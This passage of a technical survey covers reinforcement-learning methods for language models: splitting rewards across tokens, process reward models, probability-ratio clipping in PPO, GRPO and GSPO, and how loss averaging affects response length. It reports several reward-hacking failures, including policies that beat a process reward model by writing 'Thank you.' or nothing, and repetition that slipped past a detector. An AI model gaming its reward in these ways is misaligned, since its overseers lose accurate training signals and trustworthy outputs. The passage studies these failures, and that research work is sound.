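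Suppose Φ is 0.5 for the prompt, 0.6 after the first token and 0.9 after the second, and the third token ends the response. If the reward is 1, the tokens receive +0.1, +0.3 and +0.1. If a different third token leads to a reward of 0, they receive +0.1, +0.3 and −0.9. The totals are 0.5 and −0.5, which differ by 1, just as the original rewards do.

Shaping can still change how fast a policy learns. In PPO, shaped rewards with a critic V̂ give the same advantages as plain rewards with a critic V̂ + Φ, because each token's error δ<sub>t</sub> is the same in both cases. A good potential therefore has the same effect as starting with a better critic. The ideal potential is V, the true value of the prefix, which makes each token's reward equal to its exact advantage. A bad potential adds noise and, if λ is below 1, biases the update until the critic has learned to offset it.

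### Splitting the score of a finished response

Some methods divide a reward model's score among parts of the response, using values the model computes while processing the whole response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the internal representation behind the score. The method takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, scales them to add up to 1 over the response, and gives each token the corresponding share of the score. This requires almost no extra computation.

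Experiments in 2024 compared plain PPO with a version that uses attention weights to divide the reward among a response's tokens. With the attention weights, a GPT-2 model learning to write positive film reviews reached plain PPO's best reward in fewer than half the steps. A 7-billion-parameter dialogue model trained the same way won 69% of comparisons against one trained with plain PPO. On summaries, the two methods earned nearly the same average reward, 9.18 and 9.03.

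Much of the benefit didn't depend on finding the important tokens. In the dialogue task, splitting the score equally among all tokens gave an average reward of 6.44 during training, compared with 6.55 for attention weights and 5.78 for plain PPO. Equal shares did worse than plain PPO on ordinary film reviews. But when Chan and colleagues required longer reviews, of up to 160 tokens, plain PPO often became unstable, while training with equal shares stayed stable. This is expected with GAE, which at its usual setting passes little of the final reward directly to early tokens and so depends heavily on the critic for them. Chan and colleagues didn't tune the settings extensively, so better ones might have made plain PPO stable.

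They also present the method as potential-based shaping, which would guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But their potential is the score of the finished response multiplied by the attention weights so far, so it depends on text that the policy hasn't written yet and isn't a function of the prefix.

The difference matters in the two-token example, where only the second token decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. Suppose the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The second token then receives 0.1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the gap is a tenth of what it should be. A true potential would subtract the same number in both cases and leave the gap at 1. Without a KL penalty, the policy would still learn to prefer the right token. With a KL penalty on each token, the second token would receive the full penalty but only a tenth of the reward, so training would settle on a different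 policy. Chan and colleagues often leave part of the undivided score at the end of the response, which reduces this distortion.

Attention weights are also never negative, so a false sentence in a well-scored response still gets a positive reward. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) later found that attention weights did worse than plain PPO on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to questions. With Llama 3 8B, the average reward was 2.48 with attention weights, 3.97 with plain PPO and 2.51 before reinforcement learning.

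### Scoring every prefix

RED uses the reward model's scores for unfinished text instead. Each token's reward is the change in the score when the policy adds that token:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

These rewards add up to the score of the whole response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response, so this is potential-based shaping, with the reward model's score as the potential. The shaping can also give a token a negative reward when the rest of the response is good.

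On Nectar, the method raised the average reward from 1.46 to 3.48 with Llama 7B and from 3.97 to 5.63 with Llama 3 8B. In GPT-4's judgments, Llama 7B's win rate against the model before reinforcement learning rose from 33.5% to 59.5%, and its loss rate fell. Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 38% to 44.5%, but its loss rate rose almost as much, from 25.5% to 31.5%. Some of the extra reward may therefore have come from flaws in the reward model.

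Using a reward model's scores for prefixes as a potential carries the same risk that Yuan and colleagues found when they initialized PPO's critic with a reward model's weights. Li and colleagues tested how accurate the token rewards need to be by adding random noise as large as the rewards' natural variation within a response, while keeping their total fixed. The method still beat plain PPO, so the rewards don't have to be precise. But the noisy rewards still contained the original signal, so the test doesn't show whether that signal was necessary.

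*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) takes token rewards from a DPO model, whose scaled log-ratios can serve as implicit rewards. Its method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO and then runs PPO on a new policy. Each token receives the DPO model's log-ratio minus the usual KL penalty, and the last token also receives the score of an ordinary reward model. This changes the response's total reward as well as how that reward is distributed across tokens, because it adds the DPO model's reward for the whole response.

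Their follow-up tests separate the two effects. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Rewards in PPO | Where the DPO rewards go | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | – | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| DPO model and reward model | End of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| DPO model and reward model | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
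| DPO model and reward model (RTO) | Each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| DPO rewards subtracted again at the end | Each token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three middle rows have the same total reward and differ only in how it is spread over the response. Performance improves as the rewards become denser. In the last row, the DPO rewards cancel out over the response, so the total is just the reward model's score. The running sum of log-ratios depends only on the prefix, so this version is pure potential-based shaping, and it does about as well as RTO.

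This is good evidence that where a fixed total reward is placed within a response can matter a great deal in PPO. However, it comes from one base model and PPO runs whose critics may have been poor. Since shaping acts like an addition to the critic, a better critic might have produced some of the same improvement. The first row also isn't a perfect control, because it uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO adds a 1-billion-parameter reward model to its DPO model.

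RTO matched plain PPO on AlpacaEval 2 with about one eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues support this result with a theoretical argument about search. Suppose the vocabulary has A tokens, responses have H tokens, and the reward of a response is the log of the probability that a strong model gives it. They assume that the best response has a probability of at least A<sup>−ξ</sup> for some ξ. A learner given only the total reward of each response may have to try all A<sup>H</sup> responses. If it is also given the reward of each token, it can reject every continuation of a prefix once the prefix's probability falls below A<sup>−ξ</sup>, because adding tokens can't raise that probability. It then has to try at most A<sup>ξ+1</sup> responses. For A = 2, H = 20 and ξ = 5, this lowers the maximum from about a million responses to 64.

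The proof assumes that the learner observes the true token rewards. RTO has to infer them from preferences between whole responses, which often don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. The proof also compares against a learner that can't generalize from one response to another, whereas a language model can. The proof explains why good token rewards would be valuable, but it doesn't explain why RTO would estimate them well.

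### Sentences, segments or tokens

Many tokens are fragments of words, and it is hard to say what a fragment contributes before the word is complete. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a reward model to score short segments. A new segment begins wherever the language model is uncertain about the next token, because text within a phrase should be easier to predict than the start of a new one. The reward model still learns from preferences between whole responses, and is trained to give the preferred response a higher average segment score.

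Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, won 31.1% of length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 comparisons when trained using PPO with segment rewards. It won 27.8% with token rewards, 27.1% with whole-response rewards and 25.6% with sentence rewards. Segment rewards also did best with two other models. The ranking of the other reward types was less consistent. On Arena-Hard, token rewards did worse than whole-response rewards with Phi-3-mini but better with both other models.

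The reward model was trained on the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximized their sum. Ten segments averaging 0.5 sum to 5, while twenty averaging 0.4 sum to 8, so maximizing the sum would favor the longer response even though the reward model ranks it lower. Yin and colleagues normalize each score using the mean and spread of scores at that point in a response, so an extra segment of ordinary quality adds roughly zero reward. Without normalization, responses were longer and the win rate was 19.6%, barely above the 18.9% of the model before training, so the gain from segments depends heavily on how the rewards are scaled.

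The same paper tried scoring segments with an ordinary reward model trained on complete responses. The win rate fell to 14.4%, and the average response shrank from 1,473 characters before training to 691. This is probably because such models often give unfinished text low scores, so each extra segment lowers the total. RED's differences mostly cancel when added together.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a response's score among single tokens may amplify noise, because people's preferences are noisy and concern whole responses. Their method replaces each sentence with variants, measures how the score changes, and uses the results to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The concern is reasonable, but RTO's results kept improving as rewards were assigned to smaller units, down to single tokens.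 The right level probably depends on how well a method can estimate rewards at that level.

### Process reward models: the sum or the worst step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If it is trained on human labels of which steps are right or wrong, it adds information that a check of the final answer doesn't contain. Such models had worked well for choosing the best of many finished solutions, but less well in training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the usual practice of adding up the step rewards, and propose a method called PURE that uses the lowest step reward instead.

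They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual steps in math solutions, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table shows one solution from training. Its first three steps only discuss the problem, and the remaining six try to solve it. The first error is in the fifth step. The last two columns show the credit for each step before subtracting a baseline.

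| Step | Process reward | Credit with the sum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, each step's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards. The first three steps receive strong positive credit even though the solution is wrong, and every attempt to solve the problem receives negative credit. The policy therefore learned to keep "thinking" without solving anything.

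PURE multiplies each reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards, then adds up the results as before:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

The table uses τ = 1, and the training runs used 0.1. As τ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. That step and all earlier ones then receive the minimum reward as their credit, and later steps receive zero.

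On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both runs with summed rewards collapsed at step 25, including one that also used a verifier. By step 80, their average score on five math benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Training with PURE stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3 without a verifier, while training with only a verifier reached 48.3. Runs with PURE matched the verifier run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many steps.

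The sum and the minimum are different goals, so the collapse isn't a clean test of credit assignment. A solution with ten good steps, each scoring 0.9, and one fatal error scoring −0.9 has a sum of 8.1 and a minimum of −0.9. A correct solution with three good steps has a sum of 2.7 and a minimum of 0.9. The sum ranks the wrong solution higher, so even perfect credit assignment would train the policy to write it. A test of credit assignment alone would have to score each response by its worst step in both runs and vary only how that score is divided among the tokens.

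PURE's credit isn't exact for its own goal either. Suppose the worst step so far scored 0.5, and the last step can score 0.4 or 0.6. With τ close to zero, the last step gets a credit of +0.4 if it scores 0.4, because that is the new minimum, and no credit if it scores 0.6, so the update favors the worse step. As with attention weights, the credit for earlier steps depends on what comes later, so leaving that credit out of a later step's return does more than remove a baseline.

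The faster learning is better evidence for adding information about reasoning steps, because the process reward model contributes human judgments that the verifier run doesn't use. Running the model also adds computation to every training step, so using 30% of the training steps doesn't reduce computation to 30%.

PURE also did not prevent the policy from exploiting the process reward model. At step 270 of the run without a verifier, process rewards rose while correctness fell sharply, and the same problem appeared in every run that relied on process rewards alone. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening can score well even when it is the entire response.

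Giving the verifier the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, and the combined run reached the highest average score, 53.3. Most of its lead came from one small contest benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and both single-reward runs scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the combined run averaged 46.0, against 45.4 for process rewards alone and 45.3 for the verifier alone. The combination also scored highest on the two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

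Another failure came from the baseline. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from the reward for each step. If that average is 0.2, a one-step response with a total reward of 0.8 has an advantage of 0.6 at the start. A four-step response with the same total has an advantage of zero, because the method subtracts 0.2 four times. The policy learned to write its whole response as one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. The baseline was invalid because the total subtracted depended on the number of steps in the response. Cheng and colleagues replaced it with a baseline computed over token positions and divided by the maximum response length instead of the actual length.

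The verifier could also reinforce repetition. In a run that doubled the process rewards, it accepted some long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Marking such responses as wrong didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### Credit from a teacher that has seen the answer

A process reward model requires step labels or many sampled continuations. The policy itself can provide token credit with less labeling and sampling if the correct answer is added to its prompt. This "teacher" computes a new probability for each token in a response that the policy wrote without the answer. If the answer makes a token more likely, that token may have helped lead to the answer.

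In on-policy self-distillation, the policy trains to match the teacher's probabilities directly. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The policy also began to refer to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. The teacher's probabilities depend on information the policy lacks, so the policy can't match them by reasoning better. Part of the training signal trains it to act as if it had seen the answer.

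Their alternative, RLSD, uses the verifier to determine whether to reinforce or discourage a response, and the teacher only to adjust the amount for each token. In a successful response, a token's weight is the teacher's probability divided by the policy's. In a failed response, it is the inverse. If a token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when the model sees the answer, its weight before clipping is 1.5 in a successful response and 0.67 in a failed one. Clipping limits the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Because the weights are always positive, they can't change whether a response is reinforced or discouraged.

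Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with images. It averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks with RLSD, 53.9% with GRPO and 51.5% before training. RLSD after 200 steps also beat GRPO after 400. But RLSD starts the teacher's weights at only half influence and phases them out over the first 50 steps. The teacher changes any token's credit by at most 10%, and the last three quarters of the run use ordinary uniform credit. It would be surprising if such a small and brief adjustment caused the whole gain, so repeated runs would help rule out chance.

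*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, July 2026) questions how well the teacher's probabilities indicate correctness. He, Wu and Wang took 400 responses to math problems and recomputed each token's probability under two opposite prompts, one praising the solution as correct and the other condemning it as wrong. The probabilities of about 8 to 10% of tokens changed noticeably under both prompts, and more than 91% of those moved in the same direction both times. Other pairs of prompts, including correct and incorrect reference solutions, gave similar results.

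The tokens whose probabilities changed most were words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of digits and equals signs hardly changed. Many of the digits are nearly certain after their prefix, so this doesn't prove that they deserve more credit. But if praise and condemnation change a token's probability in the same way, the change can't show whether the token helped.

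He and colleagues then let the teacher reverse the verifier's direction of credit on the tokens it changed most, this time giving it the correct answer. They tried three versions, which reversed the direction for about 1.5%, 3% and 5% of tokens. All three collapsed within about 30 updates. Reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and the responses filled with repeated words like "the" and "but". The result supports Yang and colleagues' decision to have the verifier set the direction, but it doesn't show that every use of a teacher fails.

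RLSD itself did not collapse in He and colleagues' comparison, but it didn't help much either. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored below GRPO on all five math benchmarks, averaging 69.3% to GRPO's 71.2%. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed.

He and colleagues' own method reduces the credit of the tokens that react most to the two prompts, by up to 20% before rescaling, and keeps the response's average credit the same. It beat GRPO on every benchmark, averaging 73.3% on the larger model and 53.7% on the smaller one, where GRPO averaged 49.0%. Increasing the same tokens' credit by up to 20% also improved on GRPO, though training was less stable. If the method worked by moving credit to the tokens that deserve it, moving credit the opposite way should have hurt performance. The smaller model's responses also grew from about 10,000 to 11,500 tokens under the new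 method but stayed at 10,000 or below under GRPO, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

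## Probability ratios and clipping, per token or per response

The methods in the previous section give tokens different weights on purpose. Tokens or whole responses can also get different weights when training reuses text from an older policy. Reuse is common because generating responses uses most of the compute in this kind of training. Trainers therefore generate a large batch, split it into smaller ones and take one update step on each. DAPO takes 16 steps per large batch. From the second step on, the update needs the probability ratios introduced earlier to correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one.

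### The exact correction and why nobody uses it

This correction is called importance sampling. Suppose the old policy answers correctly 20% of the time and the new one 30% of the time. A batch from the old policy then contains too few correct answers. Weighting each correct answer by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and each incorrect one by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 gives the averages that the new policy would have produced.

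For a response-level reward, the exact weight is the product of all the token ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01<sup>1000</sup>, or about 21,000. If each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004.

These weights average 1 over the old policy's responses, so a few very large weights balance many very small ones. For example, if the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical 1,000-token response has a weight of about 0.007, and only about 6% of responses have a weight above 1. A handful of responses therefore determine the update, even though it is correct on average.

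### PPO's ratio for each token

PPO gives each token only its own ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> and averages the following objective over tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

GRPO uses the same objective but gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the example, each token gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 21,000. The bias comes from leaving out the other tokens' ratios. The ratios of later tokens would correct for how the new policy would continue the response, and those of earlier tokens would correct for how often it reaches the current prefix. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the prefix correction is necessary. Without these ratios, the objective is the first-order approximation described earlier.

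Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once its probability ratio has moved far enough in the direction of its advantage. With ε at 0.2, the objective becomes constant when the ratio rises above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for a token with a negative one. A token whose ratio has moved in the opposite direction keeps its gradient, so training can correct that change.

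The limit applies to a ratio, so it affects rare tokens first. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3, which is past the upper limit, but a token that starts at 0.9 can't reach the limit because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

### GSPO's ratio for each response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed applying both the ratio and the clip to the whole response. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

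$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T},\qquad \min\big(s A,\ \text{clip}(s,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

In the example, s is 1.01, and every token in the response gets that weight. Taking the root keeps a few tokens from changing the ratio drastically, and lets the same pair of clipping limits work for responses of different lengths.

One argument for GSPO is that GRPO's objective is "ill-posed" because each token weight depends on a single sample from the next-token distribution. This argument is weak, because a single weighted sample is noisy but not biased, and the noise averages out over a batch. Another argument is that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. That would justify using the full product of the token ratios, but GSPO takes a root of this product, and the result is no longer an importance weight.

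GSPO's limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, so the weight barely changes before it is clipped. The method is therefore close to plain REINFORCE on responses from a slightly older version of the model, with a rule for dropping responses whose probability has changed too much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the weight and keeping the clip. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from the clip.

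### What each rule drops

The table compares the two rules on a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage. It uses the upper limits from the GSPO experiments, which were 1.27 for a token under GRPO and 1.0004 for a response under GSPO.

| Token ratios | Product | Geometric mean | Per-token clip | Per-response clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.01 | 21,000 | 1.01 | Keeps every token | Drops the response |
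| One 1.4, the rest 1 | 1.4 | 1.0003 | Drops one token | Keeps every token |
| Half 1.5, half 0.67 | 1 | 1 | Drops 500 tokens | Keeps every token |

The per-response rule can discard many tokens whose probabilities have changed little along with a few that have drifted. An average can also hide large local changes, as the last row shows. GSPO's limit lets long responses drift further in total. At a geometric mean ratio of 1.0004, a response of 1,000 tokens has become 1.5 times as likely, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times. *HISPO* (2026) uses ratios for segments of a response as a compromise between the two rules. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) raises the concern that GSPO's narrow limits may slow learning.

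*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that when clipping sets a response's reward gradient to zero, a KL penalty in the loss still contributes to the update from that response.

Unequal clipping limits can also change the balance between good and bad responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), GSPO's lower limit was tighter than its upper one, and it dropped more responses with negative advantages than with positive ones. Responses with positive advantages then dominated the update, and the paper links this imbalance to GSPO's tendency toward shorter responses.

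### Keeping the rare tokens

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, attributes GRPO's failure to develop long chains of thought mainly to the per-token clip, based on ablation experiments. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in a solution, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch, so the clip removed them from most of the 15 updates that followed.

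MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, weights each token's log-probability gradient by min(ρ<sub>t</sub>, c) times the advantage, where c is a cap on the ratio. If the probability of "Wait" rises from 0.02 to 0.03, its ratio is 1.5. PPO with a limit of 1.2 would stop reinforcing the token, whereas CISPO with a cap of 1.2 would continue, with a weight of 1.2 times the advantage. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias to control variance without losing any token's gradient.

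On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. Words like "Wait" may not explain the gain, because CISPO also keeps every other token that the clip would have dropped. In experiments by He, Wu and Wang, lowering the credit of similar words improved on GRPO, and so did raising it.

### The Qwen team's two accounts

The GSPO experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, in which only a few of the subnetworks, called experts, process each token. The researchers split each batch into four parts. For the same amount of computation, GSPO reached higher training accuracy than GRPO and better results on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about 100 times as large a share of the tokens. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Another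 possible explanation is that GSPO's much tighter clipping limit kept the updates closer to on-policy.

In mixture-of-experts models, token ratios can also jump because an update changes which experts the model chooses. After a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different. To train properly, GRPO needed Routing Replay, which reuses the old policy's choice of experts. GSPO didn't need it, because the jumps largely average out over a response.

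Five months later, much of the same team defended token ratios. Zheng and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on another 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in the paper that derives it. When they used each batch for only one step, the most stable method was REINFORCE with token ratios that corrected only for differences between the generation and training software. When they removed those ratios, training soon collapsed.

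With two or four steps per batch, leaving out either clipping or Routing Replay also caused an early collapse. Stable runs reached similar peak accuracy whether they used one step per batch or several. The experiments kept per-token clipping and didn't compare it with GSPO's clipping, so they don't show which is better. They do contradict the earlier claim that a token-level objective is inherently unsound.

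### How much clipping matters when the policies are close

If training uses each batch only once, every ratio is 1 apart from software differences, so the choice between per-token and per-response ratios hardly matters. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) notes that clipping is rarely active on fresh batches, but that on old ones the clipping limits determine how much of the batch contributes.

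In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues found that their preference training was close to on-policy. PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and turning clipping off made no meaningful difference to learning. This is good evidence that clipping matters little when responses are short and the policy changes slowly.

Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math with GRPO, taking eight steps per batch. When they replayed saved checkpoints with large batches, clipping removed only about 0.5% of tokens, but the gradient from those tokens was more than half as large as the full gradient.

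Without clipping, runs with batches of 512 and 4,096 responses both collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 responses. Clipping delayed the collapse by a factor of two for the small batch and four for the large one. Widening the clipping limits made early learning faster, but performance later declined and one of two runs collapsed.

### What the convergence proofs cover

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) examines which methods guarantee that an idealized update never makes the policy worse. GRPO has no such guarantee, because it uses the prompt's value as the baseline for every token. In plain REINFORCE, this baseline adds only noise, as explained earlier. But clipping drops some tokens and keeps others, so the baseline terms no longer cancel.

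Suppose two equally good tokens each had a probability of 0.5, and an earlier step moved them to 0.65 and 0.35. If the advantage is positive whichever token appears, clipping removes the first token's gradient because its ratio is 1.3, but training still reinforces the second. The update therefore pushes the probabilities back toward 0.5. This bias is harmless here, so the missing guarantee doesn't mean that training will fail.

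GSPO avoids the problem for single responses because the prompt is the only state, but its guarantee holds only without division by the group's standard deviation. PPO has a guarantee if its critic is perfect. GSPO loses its guarantee for agents that act over several turns. SeeUPO restores a guarantee for these agents by treating each turn as an action and updating the last turn first, so that each earlier turn adapts to the improved later turns.

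The table shows average success rates on two benchmarks of tool use, AppWorld and BFCL v4.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2 | 30.2 |
| PPO | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| GSPO | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| SeeUPO | 53.1 | 60.8 |

PPO is the only one of the three older methods with a guarantee for several turns, but it did better than GRPO with one model and worse with the other. GSPO did better than GRPO on BFCL v4 and worse on AppWorld with both models.

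The comparison is unfair to GSPO because every method used clipping limits of 0.2, which is 500 times GSPO's original upper limit. A successful response of 1,000 tokens would have to become 10<sup>79</sup> times as likely before clipping took effect, so GSPO ran with practically no clipping.

### Comparisons in one codebase

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and fitted curves to estimate each method's eventual success rate. In a basic setup, the estimates were much higher for GSPO and CISPO than for DAPO. In the final, improved setup, replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss left the estimate about the same, but CISPO approached it faster, with an exponent of 2.01 against 1.77 in the fitted curve.

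One of the improvements was higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues tested this change separately, it raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduces the mismatch between the generation and training software, and they report that it helps losses like GRPO's and DAPO's most. Numerical errors in the ratios therefore probably caused some of the early disadvantage of per-token clipping.

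The methods also differed in how much tuning they needed. DAPO's performance ceiling changed with its upper clipping limit, while CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO worked poorly with its original limits, but once they were about ten times wider, their exact values made little difference. Several GSPO runs diverged partway through training. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't help, even though GSPO had been promoted mainly for its stability on such models. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug that could explain the divergence but didn't find one.

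The evidence on CISPO's stability also conflicts. The Qwen team trained without clipping but capped the token ratios at 5, which is close to CISPO, and the runs collapsed. Khatri and colleagues trained with CISPO for 100,000 GPU-hours without instability. The Qwen team generated text at low numerical precision as a stress test, which may explain the difference.

Adapting the clipping limits to each group of responses can help with either kind of ratio. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) compared adaptive limits with fixed ones on six math benchmarks. With token ratios, scores were 0.1 to 1.7 points higher than with GRPO. With response ratios, they were 0.3 to 2.7 points higher than with a version of GSPO that had equal upper and lower limits. However, the score on one benchmark was 1.9 points lower than with a version of GSPO that had a wider upper limit.

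## How averaging the loss changes response length

Clipping determines which tokens contribute to an update. Training then combines the contributions of thousands of tokens from responses of different lengths, usually by averaging them. The averaging method can make responses longer or shorter, even when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

### Dividing by length changes the goal

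GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the G responses to the prompt. If the responses come from the current policy, every probability ratio is 1 and the direction of the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}g_{i,t}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where A<sub>i</sub> is the broadcast advantage of response i, T<sub>i</sub> is its length in tokens, and g<sub>i,t</sub> is the gradient of the log-probability of its token at position t. The right-hand side is the bandit update with A<sub>i</sub>/T<sub>i</sub> in place of the advantage, so GRPO trains the policy as if each response earned its advantage divided by its length. A right response with an advantage of +1 earns 0.01 if it has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000, which favors the shorter one. Wrong responses with an advantage of −1 earn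 −0.01 and −0.001, which favors the longer one.

Two papers from March 2025 proposed different remedies. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide each response's summed token losses by a constant, such as the maximum response length. They call their method Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sum the losses of all the tokens in a group of responses and divide by the total number of tokens.

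Suppose two wrong responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and each has an advantage of −1. The table shows the weight on each token's gradient and the sum of these weights over the response. It omits the correct responses that the group would also contain, and uses 2,000 tokens as Dr. GRPO's constant.

| Scheme | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
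|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response (GRPO) | −0.0050 | −0.0005 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Pool all tokens (DAPO) | −0.00091 | −0.00091 | −0.09 | −0.91 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | −0.00025 | −0.00025 | −0.025 | −0.25 |

GRPO gives the two responses equal total penalties, so each token in the long response gets only a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short one gets. The unbiased bandit update gives every token the same weight, as the other two schemes do. The usual labels are confusing because DAPO's "token-level" loss comes closer than GRPO's "sample-level" loss to treating the response as a single action.

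Pooling still leaves a small bias, because a response's own length is part of the divisor. If the long response had stopped at 500 tokens, the divisor would have been 600 instead of 1,100, and every token would have had more weight. This bias shrinks as the group grows. Pooling within each group also gives each token less weight when the prompt produces long responses. A constant divisor avoids both problems, and changing its size acts like changing the learning rate.

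Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias in five open-source implementations of PPO. Like GRPO, these implementations divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula, as Liu, Chen and colleagues write it, does not. They suspect that developers carried this division over from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-length sequences, so the divisor is constant.

### When the effects on right and wrong answers cancel

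The preference for short right answers and the preference for long wrong ones can offset each other. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, whatever the length of its response. Before any scaling, right responses have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. Dividing by the response length T gives 0.5/T half the time and −0.5/T the other half, which averages to zero for every T. The division therefore creates no general pressure here toward long or short responses.

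This balance no longer holds once the prefix indicates how likely the response is to succeed. Suppose the policy has made a mistake and now has only a 10% chance of success. If the response has a total length of 500 tokens, it receives (0.1 − 0.5)/500 = −0.0008 on average, and at 1,000 tokens it receives −0.0004. The longer response halves the penalty even if the extra tokens do nothing to fix the mistake. With a 90% chance of success, the average is positive and is larger for shorter responses. Dividing by length should therefore widen the gap between the lengths of wrong and right answers, to the extent that the policy can distinguish them while generating.

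In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object to Liu, Chen and colleagues' explanation, arguing that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. But the unbiased update also has one term per token, so the extra terms don't justify dividing by the number of tokens.

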